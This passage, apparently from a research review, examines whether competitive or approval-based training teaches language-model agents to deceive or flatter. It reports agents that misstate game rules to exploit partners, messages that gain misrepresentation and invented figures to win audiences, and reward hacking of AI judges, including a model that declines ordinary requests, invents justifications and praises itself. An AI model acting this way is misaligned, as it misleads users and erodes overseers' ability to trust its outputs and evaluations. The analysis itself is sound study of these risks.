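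Sarkar and colleagues caution that the false statements may come from a small model's poor memory. They also trained crewmates without the reward for persuading others, and those crewmates won only slightly less often. Counting invented evidence in both versions would help to show whether the reward causes it. Equal rates would make that very unlikely.

Training all the crewmates together sometimes taught them to say nothing. The impostor was then the only player who spoke, and they voted it out. This won almost every game until the impostor adapted. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so the others had to remain understandable to a player that hadn't learned their private convention.

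### Selfish play without lies

An agent can also exploit its partner without misleading it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B to make the game harder to recognise. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and its partner got none. In another game, the players divided hats, books and balls, and each could see what the items were worth to the other.

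The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. In each round, each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. The players then see both hands.

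If the players are honest and the one with the losing hand asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 points, an average of 50 per player. If both always ask for ten coins, each gets five, which gives the winner 50 points and the loser 5, an average of 27.5. But greed is rewarded within a single round, because the player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for ten coins, even though its partner loses 50.

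The researchers used multi-agent GRPO, a policy gradient method. It runs several games with the same random events, compares the rewards that followed an action with the average in the other games, and makes actions with above-average results more likely. Each agent learned only from its own reward, although both used the same weights. For Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, average rewards ended at the greedy level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and gradually fell to it.

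In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents were selfish but not deceptive. They told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins. They probably kept their habit of answering truthfully because lying would not have increased their reward, since their partner would ask for all ten coins whatever it heard.

The result changed when the partner could be persuaded. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 updates, the Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their rewards widened. In one published conversation, the Qwen agent misstated which hand wins to claim the more valuable role, and GPT-5 nano accepted this.

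Lying can earn the Qwen agent more points against such a partner. Suppose it has the losing hand. If it admits this and both agents ask for ten coins, it gets five coins, worth 5 points. If it convinces GPT-5 nano that it has the winning hand, and GPT-5 nano asks for nothing, it gets ten coins, worth 10 points. The Qwen agent scores 5 more points by lying, and GPT-5 nano scores 50 fewer.

This contrast fits the prediction that lying is rewarded when the receiver is trusting and never adapts. But the researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once, because of its cost, and report that the agent "sometimes" misstated the rule. Without a rate from before training, the false statements could be mistakes the agent already made that happened to earn reward. GPT-5 nano also needed no private information to catch the lie, since anyone who knows rock, paper, scissors can check which hand wins.

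### A remedy for greed

Piche and colleagues then replaced the ordinary update with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method mentioned earlier. Let $A_t^i$ measure how much better than expected things go for agent $i$ after the moves in round $t$. An ordinary policy gradient makes agent 1's move more probable if $A_t^1$ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

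where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If earlier rounds went better than expected for agent 1, the sum is positive and training favours moves that help agent 2. If they went worse, it favours moves that hurt agent 2.

For example, suppose that the sum multiplied by $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If a concession leaves agent 1 with 5 points less than expected and agent 2 with 50 more, it scores −5 + 0.5 × 50 = 20, so it becomes more common. If agent 2 has been greedy and the product is −0.5, the same concession scores −5 − 0.5 × 50 = −30 and becomes less common.

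Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and achieved about 86% of the full cooperative reward when dividing items. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight runs learned to ask for nearly all the coins with a winning hand and almost none with a losing one. They also stopped cooperating with greedy partners. By contrast, agents trained to maximise the two players' combined reward cooperated with everyone, and greedy agents took full advantage of them. The researchers then fixed the weights of the six successful Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because exploitation no longer increased their reward.

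The method counters selfish play, but its effect on lying is less certain. The researchers measured rewards and claims to coins, not how often agents misstated their hands. Trust-and-Split also reveals both hands after every round, so an agent that responds to past losses can punish a lie in the next round. The same training might not deter lies that nobody discovers. Shaping an opponent also does not always lead to cooperation. Piche and colleagues note that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reported models that steered their opponents into outcomes the models could exploit.

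### Messages written to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write a sales pitch for a product, a campaign speech for a candidate or a social media post about a news article. The models had no secret role, and each prompt included a factual source and an instruction to stay faithful to it. The researchers used two open models of about 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

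For each source, a model wrote two competing messages, reasoning in writing before each one. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the first model to make the majority's preferred message more probable, along with the reasoning written before it. A second method also trained that model to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

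El and Zou fine-tuned models on winning outputs, which is close to reinforcement learning. At the start of training, this pushes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE would with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But REINFORCE would then collect new messages from the changed model and reward those that won. El and Zou made a single pass over a fixed set of winners, so a model could not be rewarded for a small new exaggeration and then go on to produce larger ones. The experiment shows the effect of one round of selection, but not how far repeated competition would change the models.

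The audience saw only the two messages, so it couldn't check their claims against a product description. It also didn't learn over time, and a bad purchase had no consequences for it. This matches the bidder example with a checking rate of zero and a client who always trusts claims. The results therefore apply to competition in which false claims go undetected, and they can't show whether buyers would become suspicious.

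Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, judged each message by comparing it with its source. For sales, it judged whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any figure that did not appear in the source. Human annotators agreed with its verdict on 18 of the 20 sales pitches they checked.

In the headline results, each gain in popularity came with an increase in unwanted behaviour. A 6.3% increase in sales accompanied 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanied 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. On social media, 7.5% more engagement accompanied 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The gains in popularity are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, while the increases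 in unwanted behaviour are relative, which makes them look larger by comparison.

Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The two sales figures come from different versions of Llama, and the election figures combine a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. The table shows each model's results separately, in per cent.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama before | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and comments |
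|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
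| Social media: unsupported figures | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The sales result is much weaker than the headline increase of 14.0% suggests. That is a relative increase, from about 23 pitches with misrepresentation in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of pitches, and in two of those runs it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run. Qwen's relative increase was larger, at 57.1%, but that model won only 50.1% of its sales contests. If misrepresentation had spread because it attracted customers, one would expect that model to have sold more.

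A second set of experiments gives better evidence. The researchers repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. The version of Llama that learned from winners and comments won 57.1% of sales contests, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. This time, every run of the judge after training gave a higher misrepresentation rate than any run before training. But with the same audience, unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

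With the original audience, unsupported figures increased most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to about 49 afterwards. All three runs of the judge found almost the same change. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Llama's posts became more popular while their unsupported figures fell by more than a quarter, so competing for this audience didn't require a model to invent more numbers. Qwen's posts may have won for other reasons, such as a livelier style that happened to include more figures.

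To detect populist language, the judge looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which can be sincere or even accurate. Using them to please voters is closer to impression management than to misrepresentation. It is also the closest behaviour to flattery that the experiment measured, since the judge was not asked whether a message praised its reader.

### When the target trains too

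*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained both speakers and listeners, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* trained only the speaker. In a simplified New York City, 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations, while 100 Red agents hid their identity and tried to persuade them to pass billboards. All 250 started as copies of Qwen3-4B. After each set of journeys, a larger model turned the logs into 3,600 examples of desirable behaviour and 1,500 of undesirable behaviour. The researchers then updated the agents' weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes desirable examples more probable and undesirable ones less so.

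Training did change the weights, but the Red agents had orders to manipulate from the start, so the experiment can only show whether training made them better at it. There is little sign that it did. The share of Blue agents that passed a billboard at some point was 76.0% both before training and in the tenth generation. The lowest figure, 70.7% in the eighth generation, is a drop of eight agents out of 150, which could easily be due to chance. The score for Red's influence fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.930.

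A flat result could hide progress on both sides, because better manipulators would have faced more careful travellers. Testing the final Red agents against the original Blue agents would reveal this. That test would not fix the measure, which counts a traveller as manipulated if it passes a billboard at any time, for any reason. Blue agents immediately followed only 6.6% of Red's suggestions to visit a billboard before training and 7.3% in the tenth generation. These rates are hard to reconcile with Red having persuaded three-quarters of them.

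Sinha and colleagues attribute the gap to delayed manipulation. Of the Blue agents that initially rejected a bad suggestion, 84.6% later ended up at a billboard. Among all Blue agents, the figure was 56.6% after one contact with a Red agent and 94.8% after several. The same pattern would appear if some Blue agents wandered for longer, because they would pass more billboards and meet more Red agents. A simulation without Red agents would show how many Blue agents pass a billboard anyway. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as diagnostic and not fully causal.

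### Whether the models already knew how to deceive

The models may not have learned these behaviours from competition, since they had already read many accounts of people lying, selling and campaigning. Sarkar and colleagues found that untrained impostors also shifted blame to others, though less than trained ones did, and suggest that the models were imitating players who had spoken before them. Untrained Llama added unsupported figures to nearly 8% of its social media posts. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Red's influence was higher before training than in the tenth generation.

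The sceptic is right that none of the studies shows a model acquiring a kind of deception it could not have produced before. But selection can make an existing behaviour more common, and pretraining raises the initial rate of lying. A model that already lies 5% of the time can skip the slow early phase that the bidder went through.

Where researchers measured rates of misrepresentation, training sometimes increased them and sometimes reduced them. Qwen's unsupported figures on social media nearly tripled, which prior knowledge can't explain, because Qwen had the same knowledge before training. Llama's misrepresentation also rose in the second set of sales experiments. But Llama's posts became more accurate, the results in *CONSCIENTIA* were flat, and agents in Trust-and-Split stayed honest about their hands. For impostors' accusations and the lies told to GPT-5 nano, the published evidence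 is a description or an example, with no rates to compare.

Pretrained models also start with habits that competitive training has to overcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, models at first cooperated more than greedy players would, but lost this tendency during training. Sarkar and colleagues penalised their models for departing from the original model's wording, because with too small a penalty the conversations turned into random tokens. Such a penalty probably also suppresses any tactic that the original model rarely used, including deceptive ones. Their results might therefore understate what the reward alone would produce.

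The second of the three checks is a bigger gap. El and Zou compare each model before and after training, which shows that its behaviour changed, but fine-tuning might make a model less likely to follow the instruction to be truthful whichever messages it learns from. A fair control would train the same model on one message chosen at random from each pair. If misrepresentation rose just as much, the audience's preferences would not be responsible. It would also help to know whether the winning messages in the training data contained more false claims than the losing ones, since selection can favour misrepresentation only if it wins more often than it loses or tends to accompany something else that does.

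### Whether the behaviour carries over to other situations

A model that learns to bluff in a game matters more if it also bluffs elsewhere. The studies show that some trained behaviour carries over to new cases of the same task. El and Zou tested their models on products, candidates and articles they had not used in training, so the increases they found are not limited to memorised examples. Sarkar and colleagues tested crewmates with other room layouts, numbers of tasks and group sizes, including some they had not used in training, and the full training method generally kept its advantage. However, those tests measured the crewmates' ability to win, not the impostors' ability to mislead.

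Persuasiveness can carry over from simulated audiences to people. El and Zou asked people recruited online to choose between pairs of product descriptions, one written by a model before training and one by the same model afterward. Over 49 products, 38 participants made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. The significance test treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is somewhat less certain than it appears. The survey also doesn't show that false claims caused this preference. The judge found misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of pitches, so most of the advantage must have come from pitches it considered acceptable.

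None of these studies tested a trained model on a different kind of task, so they don't show whether a version of Llama trained to sell electronics would also invent more figures in a campaign speech. Experiments by Betley and co-authors, which El and Zou cite, give some reason to expect that it would. In those experiments, models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. But those examples were unsafe by design, whereas only one or two in a hundred of the untrained models' sales pitches misrepresented the product. A share that small might not change a model's general behaviour.

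A model could also learn to deceive only in a particular role. The impostor's role is stated in its prompt, and the model is rewarded for misleading others only when it plays that role. It may learn to lie as an impostor without becoming less honest as a crewmate. Researchers could test this by giving a trained impostor the crewmate's role and comparing the number of false statements it makes with the number made by a model never trained as an impostor.

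A useful test of the sales models would vary the audience. Researchers could give a trained model a candidate's biography and ask for both a campaign speech to voters and a plain summary that nobody will rate. If training increased unsupported claims in both, it would have made the model less accurate in general. If it increased them only in the speech, the model would have learned to make such claims when trying to win people over, and that behavior is more likely to reappear wherever its reward depends on another agent's opinion.

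## Experiments that reward approval from other agents

El and Zou trained models to write messages that an audience would choose, but they didn't count how many complimented their readers. Other experiments come closer to flattery because they reward agents directly for winning approval. That approval comes either from other agents, which can receive approval in return, or from an AI judge, which only gives a score.

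### Programmed flatterers in a reputation game

Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, made flattery one of several fixed strategies that agents can use to appear honest. The agents talk in pairs, and only about how honest a third agent or one of the two speakers is. In each round, every agent starts one conversation by choosing a partner and whose honesty to discuss, and each of them then says what it believes or lies. The main simulations have three agents. Black tells the truth 97% of the time, cyan 80% and red 27%, and the researchers varied red's strategy.

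Each agent stores its belief about another as two numbers, $\mu$ and $\lambda$, which are roughly the honest and dishonest statements it thinks the other has made. The other's reputation with that agent is

$$\bar{x}=\frac{\mu+1}{\mu+\lambda+2}$$

which is 0.5 when the agent knows nothing. When an agent hears a statement, it estimates the probability $y$ that the speaker is being honest. If the statement is honest, the listener should accept the new information in it and credit the speaker with one more honest statement. If it is a lie, the listener should ignore the content and record one more lie. The listener combines the two possibilities,

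$$P(x)=y\,P_{\text{honest}}(x)+(1-y)\,P_{\text{lie}}(x)$$

and then stores the single pair of numbers that comes closest to this mixture.

For example, suppose a listener has counted 7 honest and 5 dishonest statements from red, which gives red a reputation of 0.57. Red now claims a record of 23 honest statements and one lie. If the listener fully believes this, red's reputation rises to 0.82. If it gives the claim a 57% chance of being honest, the reputation rises to 0.69, and at a 10% chance the reputation barely changes. In both doubtful cases, the stored numbers also shrink from a total of 12 to about 5 or 8, so the listener becomes less certain about red.

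Ordinary listeners judge a statement partly by the speaker's reputation and partly by how far it departs from what they already believe. They also notice when a speaker "blushes", which speakers do on one lie in ten, and they trust statements that make the speaker look bad. A liar therefore does best by guessing what the listener believes and shifting that belief a little.

Flattery is useful here because of how agents choose friends and enemies. When an agent hears a statement about itself, it treats the speaker as a friend if the statement is more favourable than the median of what the others last said about it, and as an enemy if it is less favourable. Agents that lie then speak well of their friends and badly of their enemies. The allocator example needed the extra assumption that praise improves treatment even when it contains no useful information, whereas here the programmers built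 that assumption into the rules. Friendship matters most when agents are dishonest, because honest agents report what they believe regardless of whom it favours.

A flattering agent makes its partner the topic of conversation and, when it lies, lies in the partner's favour. Enßlin and colleagues combined this strategy with other basic strategies and ran the main combinations 100 times each.

| Red's strategy | What red does | Red's average reputation |
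|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Picks partners and topics at random and lies at its usual rate | about 0.2 |
| Deceptive | Always lies | about 0.4 |
| Clever | Always lies and keeps better track of what others believe | about 0.4 |
| Manipulative | As clever, but flatters and seeks out the agents with the worst reputations | highest of the six |
| Dominant | As clever, but promotes itself to the agents with the best reputations | about 0.4 |
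| Destructive | As clever, but attacks its enemies, seeks out the agents with the best reputations and never blushes | about 0.45 |

The manipulative red was also nearly five times as likely as the clever one to have a reputation above 0.95. The dominant red reached that level twice as often as the manipulative one, although its average was lower. Flattery therefore looks like the better strategy for a good average reputation, and self-promotion looks better if the only goal is to reach the top.

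It is less clear how much of this success came from the praise. The manipulative strategy adds both flattery and a preference for partners with poor reputations to the clever strategy, and the 100-run comparison doesn't separate their effects. The researchers show only one run with flattery alone, in which red did slightly better than with most other basic strategies. They attribute this mainly to the choice of topic, since red has fewer chances to talk about itself and admit that it is dishonest when it talks about its partners. An agent that discussed its partners without praising them might have done as well.

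When the red agent was manipulative, its praise led the black and cyan agents to believe they were more honest than they were. Red also nearly monopolised their friendship, which left black and cyan permanent enemies of each other. Because they replied to red with statements about themselves, red was also well informed about how honest they were.

Honesty was a poor way to win approval in this game. Even with an ordinary red, black's average reputation was only about 0.65, well below its true honesty of 0.97. Black usually said what it believed, so its statements often contradicted the group's opinion, and the others took that as a sign of lying. Dishonest agents found it easier to stay on good terms. When the researchers added a fourth and a fifth agent that lied about two-thirds of the time, the dishonest agents' reputations tended to rise and fall together, partly because they befriended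 each other more easily.

In those larger groups, the destructive red agent had a higher average reputation than the manipulative one. How well flattery works probably depends on how many others flatter. The friend rule is relative, so if every agent flattered, an agent would have to be more generous than the median to win a friend. The simulations had only one flatterer at a time, so its success doesn't show that a second or third would do as well.

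The strategies are all programmed, so the simulation measures how flattery affects an agent's reputation, not whether agents would learn to flatter. Repeatedly copying the agents with the best average reputations would favor the manipulative strategy in the groups of three. Enßlin and colleagues leave to future work whether such strategies would develop through trial and error or evolution.

### Likes and kind words as rewards

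Language models can try out their own ways of winning approval. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, simulated a social network where 30 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, discussed climate change for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent either took three actions, which could be public posts, comments or private messages, or did nothing. The agents also voted on each other's public content.

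The researchers defined five rewards based on reasons why people use social media. The one for self-presentation combines how much an agent posts with how others react. If $n$ of an agent's $N$ actions are posts, and those posts receive $L^+$ likes and $L^-$ dislikes from a network of $V$ agents, the reward is

$$R=(1-\beta)\frac{n}{N}+\beta F,\qquad F=\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh\left(\frac{L^+-L^-}{\max(1,n)\,(V-1)}\right)\right]$$

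where $\beta$ sets the weight on approval. The function tanh keeps the result within fixed limits. For a single post in a network of 30, $F$ is 0.5 if likes and dislikes balance, 0.75 if there are 20 likes and 4 dislikes, and 0.88 if all 29 other agents like the post.

This formula does not include accuracy, so a post that wins likes by flattering its readers earns as much as one that wins them by informing. But an agent can also raise its reward by posting more. If $\beta$ is 0.5, writing three posts instead of one adds 0.33 to the reward, provided the average reaction stays the same. Moving from a divided audience to unanimous approval adds only 0.19. An increase in this reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to ingratiate itself.

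The reward for emotional support is closer to a reward for being liked. It is the average of $(s+1)/2$ over the comments and private messages an agent receives, where $s$ is a message's sentiment, from −1 for hostile to 1 for supportive. An agent that receives none gets zero. To raise its reward, an agent has to get others to send it kind messages, and an obvious way to try is to write kindly to them.

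The agents adapted without any change to their weights. Each agent saw its previous reward and recent messages, drew on a memory of earlier conversations and planned its next actions. In some runs, a separately prompted "coach" suggested whom to approach, on what topic and in what tone. Rewards generally rose over the rounds with and without the coach. The coach sped up early progress on some rewards. Final levels were broadly similar, though somewhat higher with the coach for emotional support and for coordination, which rewarded mentions and replies.

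Schneider and colleagues attribute the fairly high scores for emotional support to the generally positive behaviour of most agents. We would expect this behaviour from a model already trained to be pleasant, so the scores alone can't show that the reward made the agents friendlier. The main results cover rewards and the shape of the network, and don't include a measure of flattery.

One of the experiment's other rewards would be a good control, though, because it depends only on how new and varied an agent's reading is, so nobody's approval affects it. Researchers could count compliments over the 15 rounds for agents with this reward and for agents that earn reward from likes or kind messages. If compliments increased only in the second group, approval would be the likely cause. The comparison should leave out the coach, since an agent that follows a tip to sound supportive hasn't discovered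 the tactic itself.

### Training against an AI judge

When developers can't check an answer automatically, they often have a language model score it and use the score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge's weights usually stay fixed while the other model trains, so the judge can't adapt if that model learns to exploit it.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the next line of everyday conversations between two people. Another copy of the same model compared each line with what the person had really said, and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. After about 1,000 training steps, scores had risen to about 1.8 out of 2 for the versions that reasoned in writing before answering, and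 about 1.4 for those that didn't.

The researchers then tested whether the models had improved at the task. They measured the average log-probability each model gave to real human replies, where closer to zero is better. They also asked two people to choose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Average log-probability of the human reply | Contests won against the human reply |
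|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Human replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Human replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Training for the judge's approval made the model much worse on both measures. The models in the last two rows serve as controls because they started from the same weights and learned from the same conversations, but no judge scored them. In the last row, the model's reasoning earned reward only for making the real reply more likely. Reasoning improved the results in that case but worsened them when the judge gave the reward.

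The judge-trained models wrote far too much. They repeated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and sometimes offered several replies at once. In one published example, a model that reasoned before answering was overly accommodating, with repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. This is the closest the experiment comes to flattery, but Gandhi and colleagues don't report how common it was.

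The politeness was also directed at the other person in the conversation, not at the judge. It may have been part of the padding in long replies, which scored well because they had more chances to include the information the judge rewards. Researchers could test this by removing the affirmations and scoring the replies again. If the scores stayed the same, the politeness had not earned the reward.

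The same tactics worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training, and failed completely with people. This suggests that the model had learned one judge's weaknesses rather than a general way to please.

A second experiment produced a more transferable result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three other models to get high scores from these smaller judges.

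Most models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the full 9 points from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they found that in every answer it declined an ordinary request, invented a justification and praised its own response.

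Praising one's own work is impression management, not flattery. Still, the self-praise shows that a model can learn through weight updates to add favourable descriptions of itself when another model's opinion determines its reward. It's unclear how much of the reward came from the self-praise, since the answers also used other methods to mislead the judge.

The tactic worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). On difficult prompts it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. Telling gpt-oss-120b to watch for the tactic didn't stop it. However, the two Qwen models trained with the same kind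 of reasoning judge didn't reach comparable scores, so the result depends on the model as well as the reward.

Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as the models discovering effective strategies. Lying spread with similar timing in the bidder example.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because agreement on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a judge will score answers that a model has optimised for its approval. On ordinary answers, one reasoning judge had an agreement score of 89.3 with gpt-oss-120b, and a judge that didn't reason but had a detailed scoring guide scored 89.7. Yet models trained with the second judge went on to earn high scores from it and low ones from gpt-oss-120b.

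### Adding a critic

One remedy is to train an opponent that gains when the judge withholds approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to difficult mathematics problems. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. A solver wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The solver and critic were the same Gemini model with different prompts. The judge was a smaller Gemini model with fixed weights.

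For each solution, the judge voted eight times. If a fraction $r$ of the votes favoured the solver, the solver received $r$ and the critic $1-r$, apart from penalties for things like excessive length. With six votes out of eight, for instance, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The comparison runs had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution.

To see whether approval still meant anything, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones:

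$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, $TN$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

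Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the solver becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The solver's approval rate rises from 75% to 96%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20.

Similarly, in the runs without a critic, the solver's reward increased while its accuracy and the judge's coefficient declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver kept most of the accuracy it had gained. Its highest accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

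The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. But some of that stability may have come from slower training. They used a quarter of the learning rate in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's original answers. With either change, a solver would take longer to discover how to exploit the judge.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in which the solver's accuracy increased but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. An opponent helps only if it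 can win more easily by exposing real faults than by inventing them.

Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy and bragging among the behaviours that imperfect judges tend to reward, but they measured correctness rather than either behaviour. A critic should be able to challenge a solver that exaggerates the quality of its work, because the critic can check the claim against the work. A compliment to the judge is harder to check, as in the allocator example. The critic could point out that the compliment is irrelevant, but a judge that responds to praise might then favour a critic that also compliments it.

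### What agreement does to a group's accuracy

The critic's reward gives it a reason to disagree. In groups without such a reward, agents may prefer to agree with each other, which can make the group less accurate even if no agent says anything false about another.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because their errors often cancel out. Now suppose the first agent announces its answer, and each of the others has a 50% chance of copying it instead of answering independently. The majority is then right about 73% of the time. If the others always copy the first answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

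Agreement also becomes less informative. When the agents decide independently, they are unanimous 17% of the time, and only 1.4% of those answers are wrong. When the agents simply agree in half of their answers, they are unanimous 42% of the time, and 13% of those answers are wrong. Someone who treats consensus as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the group more often, even though its unanimous answers are less reliable.

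In one run of the reputation game, Enßlin and colleagues used uncritical listeners, which don't become suspicious of statements that contradict their beliefs. The agents' opinions of cyan converged on a value well below its true honesty, and they became so confident that they effectively ruled out the correct value. Even cyan came to share the mistake, although it knew when it was lying. The agents were repeating each other's opinions, and they mistook some echoes of their own earlier statements for new evidence.

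These agents agreed because they believed each other, not to win approval. Rewarding approval could produce the same loss of accuracy. If each agent gained 1 point whenever the first speaker liked its answer and nothing for being right, agreeing would be the best policy even for an agent that knew the first speaker was wrong. Rewarding the group's accuracy would discourage this, but only weakly in a large group, where one agent's vote rarely changes the result.

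### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows an agent learning, without instruction, to flatter another learning agent for information or resources. The reputation game includes agents that return favours, but its flatterer is programmed to flatter. In *Learning to Make Friends*, agents choose how to win approval, but their weights don't change and the results don't include a measure of flattery. The experiments with judges do change the weights and show that approval can reinforce excessive politeness and self-praise. But those judges never learn, can give only a score, and weren't the ones being complimented.

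A direct test could use the shared budget again. Five language models would work on separate projects, and a different one would control the budget every ten rounds. Each would earn reward only for progress on its own project, and all five would keep learning. The researchers would measure the share of each agent's praise that goes to the agent controlling the budget. An agent that is merely polite should praise the other four equally, so about a quarter of its praise would go to the controller. If that share rose to 60% during training and the extra praise shifted to each new controller, politeness alone couldn't explain it.

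A second group should train the same way, except that a fixed formula should divide the money, so that the budget holder has none to allocate. If agents in this group also praised whoever held the title, the models would probably be imitating how people treat their superiors. If agents praised the holder only when the holder could allocate money, the reward would be the better explanation. Letting the budget holders learn would also show whether they learn to discount praise from agents whose projects perform badly, which would reduce the reward for flattery.

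## Experiments in which language models adapt without retraining

An agent built on a language model can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, because its output also depends on the text in its prompt. Some agents have a memory, a record of earlier events that the software adds to each prompt. In others, the model reflects by reading an account of what happened and writing down what to do differently. The model may also rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions for every later interaction.

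Results can also select behaviour without retraining. Suppose an agent loses a contract, concludes that it should have promised an earlier delivery date, and adds this to its instructions. The loss has made a false promise more likely, as a weight update might have done, but the effect depends on how the model explains the loss. The bidder with one weight discovered lying by chance and was slow to adopt it. A language model was trained on text about people who overpromise, so it can adopt the tactic after a single defeat without having tried it. It can also be wrong about why it lost. A policy gradient averages over many rounds, so luck tends to cancel out, whereas an agent that reflects on its results may draw a firm lesson from one unlucky contest. A change to the instructions is easier to inspect and undo than a weight update, because a researcher can read the new text and delete it.

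### Strategies that pass from one generation to the next

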